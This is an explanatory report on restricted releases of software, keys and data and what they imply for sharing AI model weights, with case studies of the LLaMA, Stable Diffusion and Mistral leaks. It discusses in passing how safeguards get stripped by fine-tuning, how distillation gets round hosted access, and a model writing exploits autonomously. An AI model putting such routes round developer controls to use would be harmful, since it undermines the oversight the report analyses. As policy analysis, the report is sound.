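# Restricted releases of software, keys and data: how they failed, which held, and what that implies for AI model weights

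## What a restricted release is and how it ends

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA (the file of numbers that makes the model work) to researchers it approved case by case. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) set out the terms. A week later, anyone could download the weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*.

Meta attempted a restricted release, in which an owner gives some people access to a thing and withholds it from the public. The practice is much older than AI. Software companies have shown source code to selected customers, and statistical offices have let vetted researchers work on confidential records. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that some research on how models work needs the weights themselves, which a programming interface does not provide. AI developers may want to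 support that research without giving the weights to everyone. Whether a restricted release can last depends a good deal on exactly what the approved people receive.

### Weights as a file

A current AI model is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, which then define how the model behaves. The money spent developing a model goes into producing these numbers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

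The result fits on a portable hard drive. Llama 3.1 405B, a later Meta model, has 405 billion weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists 810 gigabytes as the memory needed to load it at its original precision of two bytes per weight. Rounding every weight to a single byte halves that figure. *Beyond Release* puts DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model of similar standing at the time, at about 1.3 terabytes.

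*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what a person needs besides the weights file to run a model: the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces the model works on), a full account of the model's architecture, and some code. The person also needs hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors for running Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000 for the rounded version and $300,000 for the original, not counting the servers. That is a real obstacle for a hobbyist but a small one for a company or a government, and people can rent such machines by the hour.

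A copied file is identical to the original, and the original stays where it was, so after a theft the owner has no missing file to notice. Nobody can recall a published file, because the owner would have to find everyone who has a copy, persuade each of them to delete it, and check that they had.

This has happened to Microsoft twice. In April 2024 its researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and took it down a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In August 2025 the company published VibeVoice, which turns text into speech. On 5 September Microsoft announced that it had removed the code after finding that people were using the tool in unintended ways. One user had uploaded a copy of the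 largest version's weights the day before, and *vibevoice-models*, a community collection, lists that copy as its source.

An owner keeps some legal remedies. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted LLaMA, and a licence can forbid particular uses. But a takedown doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional". An owner can open a closed model later but can't withdraw one that is already open.

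### The ladder of access

Several arrangements lie between secrecy and publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to an AI system, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven. Both base their levels on how much of the system outsiders can reach. For studying leaks, it is more useful to classify releases by what outsiders physically hold, because an owner can withdraw access only to what has stayed on the owner's computers.

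| Rung | What the recipient physically has | What the owner can still revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside | Nothing | Nothing, since the owner has granted nothing |
| Hosted access | A login, and whatever outputs came back | All further use, but not the outputs |
| Secure data environment | A login, and the results that passed inspection | All further analysis, but not the results |
| Gated download | A complete copy | Later downloads, updates and the legal permission, but not the copy |
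| Locked copy inside a sold product | A complete copy behind a technical lock | Updates and online services, but not the copy |
| Public release | A complete copy, like everyone else who wants one | Nothing of substance |

Hosted access lets people use software, data or a model on the owner's machines, through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do when people misuse a model: monitor the traffic, limit it, cut off a user, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to disable them three days after their launch in a dispute over a way round their safeguards (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The order concerned export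 controls, and iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reports that the company withdrew the models worldwide. If customers had held the weights, Anthropic could have disabled the models only on its own servers.

Hosted access may be open to everybody or only to approved users. Solaiman treats this as a separate choice from the technical form of the release. The weights of a public chatbot with a billion users are as restricted as those of a model that only ten laboratories may query, because nobody outside the company has them in either case.

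A secure data environment is hosted access for datasets. A researcher logs in to a computer that the data's owner controls, runs an analysis there, and asks to take out the results. The owner's staff first do an output check, which looks for problems such as a table cell covering so few patients that a reader could identify one of them. The records themselves stay on the owner's computer. The researcher could still memorise a few or photograph the screen, but copying a million records that way would be slow.

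With a gated download, approved people get their own copy. Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, offers this as a setting. According to its *Hub documentation*, a model's owner can turn on access requests and then accept or reject applicants by hand, or let the site approve them automatically. Automatic approval mostly just records who requested access. Either way, the gate controls access to the download page but not what happens to the file afterwards. Solaiman judges gating of downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism", since an approved researcher can simply send the weights to a colleague, though she acknowledges that it still adds a barrier.

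Gated downloads give developers less control than they may seem to. Toh and Jain want regulators to sort AI systems into three tiers, and they place gated downloads in the middle tier, for which they promise "monitoring and revocation where gated". Elsewhere in the same paper, they note that a developer can no longer monitor or revoke a copy once somebody has downloaded it. Both statements can be true only if the first refers to hosted systems or to people who have not yet downloaded the file.

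A locked copy is an unusual kind of restricted release because the owner doesn't approve who receives it. A player for encrypted film discs has to contain the key that unlocks them, so every buyer gets the key, in a form that the manufacturer has tried to make unreadable. Buyers have the machine at home and can spend as long as they need trying to extract the key. A company that shipped a phone or a robot with a capable model's weights inside would also be releasing a locked copy, even if it opposed open release.

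The important step on the ladder is from the secure data environment to the gated download. The owner can reverse the decision before that step, but afterwards secrecy depends on the conduct of the recipients or the strength of a lock. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed Meta on this step in a June 2023 letter, asking whether the company had considered an API or "a more limited sandbox provided by Meta" as ways of working with researchers. Hawley's office published the letter with *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

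### How a restriction ends

The most familiar way for a restricted release to end is a leak, in which a copy reaches people outside the approved group. Somebody may pass it on deliberately, leave it on an open server, or lose it to a thief. A copy can leak from the owner's own computers, so even the lowest rung carries some risk, and every gated download adds another place where a leak can happen. Suppose that each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance that a year passes without a leak is 0.999ⁿ, which is 99% for ten holders and 37% for a thousand. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real holders are not independent because they share habits, software and sometimes grievances. The example therefore supports only the general pattern that a leak becomes more likely as the number of holders grows.

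Extraction means recovering a secret from a product that contains it. The attacker works on a machine he has bought, so he needs neither a disloyal insider nor a break-in. The seller has to protect the secret in every unit for as long as it matters, but attackers only need to extract it once and share it.

In re-creation, outsiders build an equivalent without obtaining a copy. Guarding the original doesn't prevent this, but an owner can slow it by keeping the method secret. Solaiman lists the technical paper, the training code and the training settings among the components that make replication easier, and notes that developers withhold them for fear of both competitors and misuse. Users can still learn some facts through the product. Solaiman mentions that a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI was used to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through OpenAI's own API.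 Distillation makes fuller use of the same access. It means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities, which is possible with hosted access because users keep the outputs.

Re-creation is currently fast for AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, on prominent benchmarks. A model can match another's benchmark scores without matching it in every use, so the estimate is only a rough guide to how long re-creating a closed model takes.

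Finally, the owner may decide to publish. Sometimes the owner planned this from the start, and the restriction was an embargo, meaning it had an agreed end date. In other cases the owner sees that secrecy no longer achieves much, or changes its mind about the danger. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, studying possible harms between the stages. Stability AI also planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, with hosted access first and the weights afterwards. By Solaiman's account, the weights leaked after 12 days, before Stability AI had published them.

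### Two clocks

There are therefore two measures of how long a restriction lasted, both starting on the day of the first restricted release. The time to first leak runs until the first known unauthorised copy, and a secret extracted from a product counts as one. The time to general availability runs until anyone interested could get the thing or an equivalent. It ends with the first of three events: a leaked or extracted copy spreads to the public, someone makes a re-creation that others can obtain, or the owner publishes the original.

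The time to first leak and the time to general availability can be years apart, as an invented case shows. On 1 March 2010 a university gives a speech-recognition program to forty approved laboratories. In June a student at one of them copies it for a friend at a small company, who uses it and tells nobody. A lawsuit reveals the copy in 2013, but the court keeps it sealed. In March 2016 a team that has never seen the program publishes an equally good one. The time to first leak is three months, and the time to general availability is six years.

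If the student instead posts the program on a public website, the first leak and public access both come in June 2010. If the student never shares the program, there is no leak, but the public still gets it after six years. So an early leak does not always lead to early public access, and a restriction can end without any leak.

The lawsuit in the story also shows the limits of saying that a restriction "held". Until 2013 any careful observer would have said that this one had, because the word can only mean that no unauthorised copy is publicly known over a stated period, not that none exists. An intelligence service that stole a file would have every reason to keep quiet about it, and so would the student's friend. Counts of known cases also lean towards visible failures, because leaks make news and there is nothing to report when a secret is kept.

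The stated period matters too, because three months without a known leak is weak evidence about something that must stay secret for ten years. Whether anyone wanted a copy also matters, since a file that interests no one will not leak even from an unlocked server.

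## Four positions on giving weights to approved researchers only

Hardly anyone disputes that a developer can't recall model weights once someone has downloaded them. People disagree about what a developer should do with a model that seems too risky to publish but too useful to withhold entirely. Some would give copies to researchers they have vetted. Some would withhold the weights only for a time. Others would never release the weights but would let researchers study the model without receiving a copy. Still others think restricting access does more harm than good. Several people defend more than one of these positions, for different models or different kinds of research.

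### Check the recipients and give them copies

People who propose gated downloads do not promise to prevent every leak. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expect some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and look for other ways to get the benefits of publishing. Gated download is one of several they recommend. The developer would investigate each applicant and record the proposed use, the applicant's past activities and the source of funding, a duty banks call "know your customer". Only researchers whose work requires the weights would get them. Where feasible, each copy would carry a unique fingerprint identifying its recipient.

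Choosing few recipients limits how many people hold the weights. Vetting those recipients and fingerprinting their copies make each one less likely to leak the file, because a researcher who passes it on risks being identified. A fingerprint deters only people who expect to suffer for leaking, and it doesn't stop a leaked copy from spreading.

Suppose recipients leak independently and a developer wants a 90% chance that no copy leaks within five years. With ten recipients, each can have at most about a 1 in 475 chance of leaking per year. With fifty, the limit is about 1 in 2,400. No one can tell from an application form whether a university laboratory meets that standard.

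In a footnote, Seger and colleagues say they expect leaks of weights to be "frequent", because the files are fairly small and people can share them easily and without trace. Fingerprints would help trace leaked copies but wouldn't make them harder to share. They therefore support gated download only for particular collaborators and auditors, after careful vetting, when the work can't be done otherwise.

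Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, have more confidence in vetting researchers. They would leave most models open, but if a model exceeded a defined safety threshold and offered clear scientific benefits, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They base this on medical research, where two archives give data to approved researchers who must meet security standards. The US government's dbGaP archive holds data from studies of genes and disease, and UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers. Özcan and colleagues would add sandboxes, in which a wider group could experiment with a model without access to its weights.

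The comparison with medical data repositories is attractive because the repositories already exist and thousands of scientists are used to their procedures. But its strength depends on how well the repositories have prevented leaks. People are also probably more tempted to share or steal model weights, since anyone with the hardware can use them, while a leaked medical dataset harms the people in it but is of little use to most who find it.

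All this trouble makes sense only if some research really needs the weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined that belief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open-weight models, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. They sorted what researchers do with models into eight kinds of use:

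| Kind of use | Does it need the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: further training for a particular task | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination of the model's internal workings | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression: making the model smaller or cheaper to run | Yes | 27% |
| Other modifications | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining: teaching the model from a large new body of text | Yes | 8% |
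| Combining models or parts of models | Yes | 8% |
| Testing models on different hardware | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting: giving the model inputs and studying its outputs | No | Left out by design |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at 137 papers that used closed models and found almost nothing but prompting. Only eight fine-tuned a model through an API, and the researchers had to search for those specifically.

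Some of the work that needed weights was safety research. One team used its knowledge of a model's internals to design images that let it control the model's output more than 80% of the time. Another found that small edits to one layer of a model could make it give harmful answers on subjects such as biotechnology. Outsiders limited to prompting could not have done either experiment in the same way.

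The study supports gated downloads only indirectly, because all eight model families were already public. It doesn't show what researchers would do with weights that only approved people could have. Miller and colleagues also point out that developers could offer much richer APIs but hold back to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Some of the research said to need the weights may only need more access than companies currently allow. A scientist who could freely fine-tune and inspect a model on the developer's machines would have little reason to download it, unless the research was about the hardware.

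Seger and colleagues argue that when a developer decides which operations outsiders may perform, it also decides which questions they can ask, a condition they call "independence by permissions". Researchers may not even know which permissions to request for a model they have never been able to look inside. A downloaded copy removes these limits, but the developer still chooses whom to approve, and Seger and colleagues worry that companies will favour friendly applicants. They suggest that a body representing several interests should handle the applications.

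### Hold the weights back for a while

A temporary restriction can still be useful. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and uses each interval to watch for misuse and prepare for the next step. Seger and colleagues describe a version in which the developer puts successively larger models behind an API. They argue that if the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, this is a strong sign that publishing the weights would lead to harm, because people could remove the same safeguards from their own copies. They also name two drawbacks of staging, which are that a competitor that skips the stages can capture the market and that everyone who would have benefited from the model has to wait.

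The fullest recent statement of this view is *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American company Thinking Machines. The company publishes the weights of its language models Inkling and Inkling-Small, but it rejects indiscriminate release. It argues that a model's danger depends partly on the world it is released into, so the same weights do less damage once software owners have fixed the flaws that the model can find.

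Each stage therefore has a purpose. Defenders get early access through an API so that they can find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic did this with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it first gave to a small group of trusted organisations. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers to build tools that detect or block attacks, and vetted safety researchers can study its internals. The public gets monitored access before anyone gets the weights, so that the developer can see what people try to do while it can still stop them. The company compares this to the computer security practice of reporting a flaw privately to the manufacturer, so that a fix is ready when the flaw becomes public.

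Thinking Machines does not promise that every model will reach the last stage. At each point it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and some models might wait a long time. It acknowledges that each time it widens access, it also lets in more people who may misuse the model, and that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should move a model forward or stop it. Without such rules, an outsider would find it hard to tell a cautious delay from an ordinary product schedule.

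How much a delay is worth depends on what happens during it. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in 1,000 widely used programs, and early access lets their owners repair 60 a week. If the weights leak after ten weeks, attackers find 400 vulnerable programs instead of 1,000. The leak is unwelcome, but the restriction has prevented a good deal of harm. If nobody had used the ten weeks to repair anything, the delay would only have changed the date of the damage. (The numbers are invented, and attackers would need only one important program among the 400.)

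Defences against some dangers take much longer. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He is not discussing staged release, but if he is right, a delay of a few months helps computer security much more than biosecurity.

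Thinking Machines also suggests that developers could remove documents containing dangerous knowledge before training, which would leave less to guard and make the length of the delay less important. This could work if some dangerous knowledge, especially in biology, comes from particular documents rather than general reasoning, as the company thinks it may. It cites early experiments in which such filtering lowered scores on tests of harmful abilities and left unrelated abilities intact. It considers the matter unsettled, since a capable model may be able to work out the missing information.

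### Keep the file and let researchers work on it

If the trouble begins when the weights file leaves the developer's computers, the developer can keep the file there and host the model for researchers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) makes the general case for this. A weights file is information that people can inspect, copy and share, but on the right computer it is also a tool they can use to write an essay or sort a million messages. Hosted access lets people use the tool without giving them the information.

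Shevlane argues that handing out selected information is a poor way to control a technology that has both good and bad uses. An owner of medical records can disclose some facts and withhold others, but instructions and software are harder to divide. Recipients either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose developers at Microsoft worried about offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. The omission therefore stopped people who lacked persistence, whatever their intentions.

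He also takes into account the familiar weaknesses of a gated download: the developer can't take the information back, and recipients can pass it on. Trusting one laboratory therefore means trusting everyone that laboratory trusts. With hosted access, the developer can set different rules for different users and change them later.

Shevlane reviews three techniques from the research literature that could make distributed copies of a model harder to misuse. One trains a smaller, simpler model to imitate the original, so that recipients never see the original's structure. Another adds weights that don't affect the model's performance unless someone alters them, in which case they ruin it. A third makes the model work properly only with a secret key, which the developer can store in protected hardware. But he calls control over software on a user's own computer "an uphill struggle" and doubts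 that such protection would stop a determined attacker.

For research, Shevlane suggests two arrangements. An outside scientist could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or approved scientists could get deeper access through the interface, after promising not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. The second arrangement requires some of the trust that hosted access is supposed to make unnecessary, but a broken promise would do less harm than leaked weights. The scientist could pass on only what they had learned or recorded, and others would still have to rebuild the model. Shevlane leaves open how closely outsiders could examine the model before they learned too much.

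He also responds to the complaint that this arrangement gives AI companies too much power. He distinguishes the freedom to use a model as you like from power over how others use it, and argues that downloading an open model gives people only the freedom. If the public is to have that power, governments or other bodies must set rules for access, and such rules have little force once everyone has a copy. He also doesn't think that wide availability always favours the weak, since an employee can't install surveillance software on the boss. His reply works only if somebody creates that outside supervision, because until then the developer decides alone.

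After LLaMA leaked, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal made the case against gated downloads in a letter to Meta, which Hawley's office published. They called the protections "seemingly minimal" and described the model's spread as regrettable but predictable. They wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would reach the public and should have planned for misuse by people it had never approved. They pointed out that LLaMA wrote a message posing as someone's son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused. They also argued that Meta could no longer correct the copies of LLaMA the way OpenAI could keep correcting ChatGPT.

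The letter is better evidence of legislators' alarm at the leak than of careless vetting by Meta. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and with what safeguards against onward sharing, so they evidently didn't know. They also conceded that access to the full model allows research and testing that closed systems such as GPT-4 do not readily permit, and that centralising AI expertise can stifle competition.

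That concession matches the findings of Miller and colleagues and points to the main weakness of hosted access as a plan for science. Shevlane describes what a developer could offer, but three years later Miller and colleagues found that access was still very limited because companies had commercial reasons to limit it. Advocates of hosted access need developers to build something better, or governments to require it.

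### Publish, because the gate costs more than it gains

The remaining group questions whether the gate protects anyone. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give this view its most careful form. They ask about marginal risk, meaning the amount by which an open model increases the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. In other words:

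marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

A language model that explains how a pathogen spreads sounds alarming. If an encyclopedia explains the same thing, withholding the model prevents little. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing a release, and work through two cases:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images that alter pictures of real people without consent |
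|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already exist |
| Defences without open models | Layered security, defenders' own searches, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
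| Evidence of added risk | No known successful use by attackers in early 2024 | Vast numbers of images and several documented cases of harm |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Hard, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
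| Conclusion | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

So the method does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say this means only that those studies did not, by themselves, show that open models had made society less safe, not that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues weigh the uncertain gain from restriction against its drawbacks. Companies that control access decide by themselves what a model may do. When these companies retire old models, other scientists can't repeat earlier experiments. Their safety filters can also block legitimate work, such as simulations of online behavior that include abuse. Open weights also let hospitals and banks use a model without sending confidential data to its developer. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that weights alone don't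 provide all of the scientific benefits, since some questions also require the training data. They cite LLaMA as a sign that restrictions on who may use a model are hard to enforce, so weights with such restrictions may in effect be public.

By this reasoning, gating a download is useful only while outsiders can't get something equally dangerous elsewhere. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, the gate inconveniences researchers without protecting anyone. Thinking Machines justified the release of Inkling in roughly this way. It ran its own tests, engaged four outside organisations, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, to see what they could do once someone had removed the safeguards. These versions performed about as well on dangerous tasks as open models already available, and the company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

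The test has a weakness when developers apply it one after another, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each add 5% to the existing risk, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they raise the risk by 63%. Thinking Machines seems aware of this kind of problem. It calls a finding that a model doesn't extend dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", and it expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

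The answers also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low in February 2024. In April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic did not release the weights of that model, so the episode doesn't measure the risk of open models. But it makes the older rating much less reassuring, and that rating also assumed that defenders would keep the better tools. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes and meant people to repeat the assessment as models improved. They also say their framework can't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

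By the summer of 2026, large companies were publicly supporting open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations, by Microsoft's later count, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The campaign was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and others can alter the model, but they still favour open weights. They argue that defenders need models of comparable ability when attackers have advanced AI, and that many teams examining an open model will find more of its faults than one company would. They also argue that keeping the best models closed creates a few points of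 failure that a thief can breach, or that can fail in ways outsiders never see.

The signatories had commercial reasons as well. Wider use of AI helps firms such as Nvidia sell more chips, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Fortune*. Those reasons don't refute the argument, but the letter supports it with an analogy to open-source software and no measurements. The signatories ask the US government not to restrict open models prematurely, but they don't ask any company to publish a particular model, which is the decision a cautious developer faces. OpenAI and Google, which both signed, keep the weights of their leading models private.

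Anthropic did not sign. It published Amodei's reply three days later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and agrees that they widen access and strengthen competition. He disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it at least as likely to help attackers more. He wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to base their decisions on the results. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest here too, and Amodei was partly answering accusations that the company wanted to protect its business.

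Seger and colleagues give reasons to doubt the analogy with software. Public scrutiny makes open-source programs safer because someone can usually fix a flaw, and users want the fix. Fixing a model is slower and less certain. A safety update may also limit what the model can do, which gives the people most inclined to misuse it good reason to keep the old version. The signatories could reply that a closed model still has flaws, and fewer people can look for them.

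### Where they part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact, which people have already had to answer for other kinds of restricted files.

1. Do approved recipients keep their copies to themselves? Gated download depends on this more than on anything else. It matters much less to someone who wants only a delay, provided that the first leak comes after the defenders have finished their work.

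2. Can a technical lock replace trust? If a developer could send out weights that worked only for the approved recipient, leaks would lose most of their importance. Özcan and colleagues also mention encrypting a model's weights so that only people with a key can modify it, but describe such methods as early and demanding. Makers of films, games and phones have much longer experience of shipping secrets to customers.

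3. Will others build the same thing? The answer puts an upper limit on what any gate can achieve. If outsiders need nine months to produce an equivalent, then perfect secrecy and a leak in the tenth month give the public access on the same day. For a leading model, that limit depends on how far open-weight models lag behind.

4. Is a delay worth having? A short one may be enough if there are repairs to make and people to make them. Where defence takes years, or nobody has started on it, the same delay achieves little.

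5. Does hosted access hold? A thief can defeat it, and so can distillation, which Shevlane hoped to check by limiting the number of requests. Hosted access must also be good enough for the scientists who use it, because otherwise they will keep asking for the file.

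## AI weights given to approved recipients

Most approved recipients seem to have kept the weights to themselves, but one leak is enough to make a model's weights public. Meta's LLaMA and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion each leaked within about a week, and an early model from the French company Mistral leaked within about four months. The best counter-example is OPT-175B, an older Meta model. Nobody has confirmed that it leaked, though files bearing its name have been on a public website since about October 2023. These four well-known releases are not a fair sample of gated downloads.

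### LLaMA

Meta built LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and invited applications from academic researchers, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society organisations. Applicants filled in an online form, and those approved received a download link and a licence that ruled out commercial use. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* mentions industry researchers and well-known AI enthusiasts who complained that Meta had turned them down for no apparent reason.

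Meta has not said publicly how many people it approved. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked for the number in their June 2023 letter. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. In July, Meta said it had received more than 100,000 applications, many of which probably arrived after the leak made the model famous.

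The leak began on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the first posting to Thursday 2 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday 3 March. The time to first leak was therefore six or seven days. The time to general availability was the same, because the leaker used BitTorrent, which lets people who download a file pass pieces of it on to one another. Someone then proposed, on the page where Meta published LLaMA's code, that the company replace its application form with the leaked download to "save bandwidth".

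The leaker had accidentally included the download link Meta had sent him. An independent AI researcher who writes as shawwn (2023) found it among the files while he waited for the slow public download. The link still worked, so he fetched the models directly from Meta, was using them within about half an hour, and told his followers. Meta shut the link within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes uploading his own copy, which he assumes thousands of people downloaded. Meta's quick response gained it a few hours at most.

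Meta's legal response took until 20 March 2023, when an agent acting for the company sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, about a repository of shawwn's that helped people download LLaMA. In the complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), the agent asked GitHub to remove access to the repository and take action against the account holder. GitHub applied the complaint to 403 repositories, because other users had copied the original and the agent believed most of the copies infringed too. At most, the complaint made the weights less convenient to find.

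By then LLaMA no longer needed special equipment. On 11 March, Willison (2023) reported in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* that the smallest version was working on his laptop. Georgi Gerganov had written software that shrank the model to 4 gigabytes by rounding each weight to four bits instead of the usual 16. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, the largest version ran on a single data-centre processor, which shawwn said cost about $2 an hour to rent.

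Outsiders also learned to use the model well. For the first few days, people on Twitter called LLaMA a disappointment. After investigating, shawwn blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the model ramble and repeat itself. He changed a few of them and judged the results close to GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model before ChatGPT. Developers who rely on a model being hard to run to limit the damage from a leak should expect running it to get easier quickly, since everyone with a copy can work on the problem and publish what they learn.

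Meta stood by its approach. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still thought its strategy would "balance responsibility and openness". Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that Meta also said it would continue doing open research. This is a weak defence of gated download, because the people who tried to get around the approval process had succeeded, and everyone else could now use the leaked weights.

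Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all": still fairly closed to the general public, but open to any malicious person who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA* describes one group that did respect the restrictions. Stanford researchers had trained a version of LLaMA called Alpaca to follow instructions, and they withheld its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. So the licence still restrained a university team after the leak, but such teams were not the recipients people had worried about.

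In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, and largely stopped choosing recipients. Interconnects' *Llama 2* explains that Meta allowed commercial use, except in products with 700 million or more monthly users. People still had to fill in a form, but there were too many applicants for any company to examine closely. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, which was more than LLaMA had attracted in five months. Meta attributed the change to demand from researchers and the benefits of openness, and it had favoured open research before the leak, so the leak may have made the decision easier without causing it.

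### Stable Diffusion

Stability AI's image generator leaked in August 2022, half a year before LLaMA. Solaiman writes that hosted access came first and the weights leaked after 12 days, but the company's own announcements show a somewhat different sequence. According to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 people had already tested the model on Stability AI's computers when the company began giving the weights to researchers, so this was a gated download too. The French news site ActuIA reports that the release to researchers took place on 10 August and that about 1,000 received the weights.

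The model leaked before its public release on 22 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August, a week after the researchers got access, though the entry is based on a single news report. 4chan users reportedly used the leaked model to make pornographic images of celebrities.

On the first day of Stable Diffusion's restricted release, Stability AI promised that a public release would come soon, but somebody leaked the model first. The leak brought general access forward by less than two weeks, and the leaked version was slightly less trained than the final one. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a filter for unwanted images in the public package, but users could turn it off. The people making those images could therefore have made them from 22 August even without the leak.

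With a thousand recipients, a quick leak says very little against the average one. If each of them had a 1 in 1,440 chance of leaking the file in the first week, independently of the others, there would be an even chance that at least one did:

(1 − 1/1,440)^1,000 ≈ 0.5

A selection process that picked people this reliable would be good enough for lending library books or sharing records where each loss harms one person, but a single leak of model weights makes the file available to everybody.

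### The Mistral model

A developer can improve those odds by choosing fewer recipients, but a Mistral model leaked even though only a few customers had it. In late 2023, to start work quickly with selected customers, Mistral gave them a model it had made by retraining Llama 2. On about 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that it was Mistral's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it.

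Mensch said that Mistral finished the main training of the leaked model on the day it released Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. Customers can't have had the leaked model much before then, so the first leak came about four months at most after they received it.

An employee of a company Mistral had approved leaked the file. Shevlane raised this problem, that a developer has to trust everyone a recipient trusts. A developer knows how many organisations it has approved but usually has to guess how many people that gives access to.

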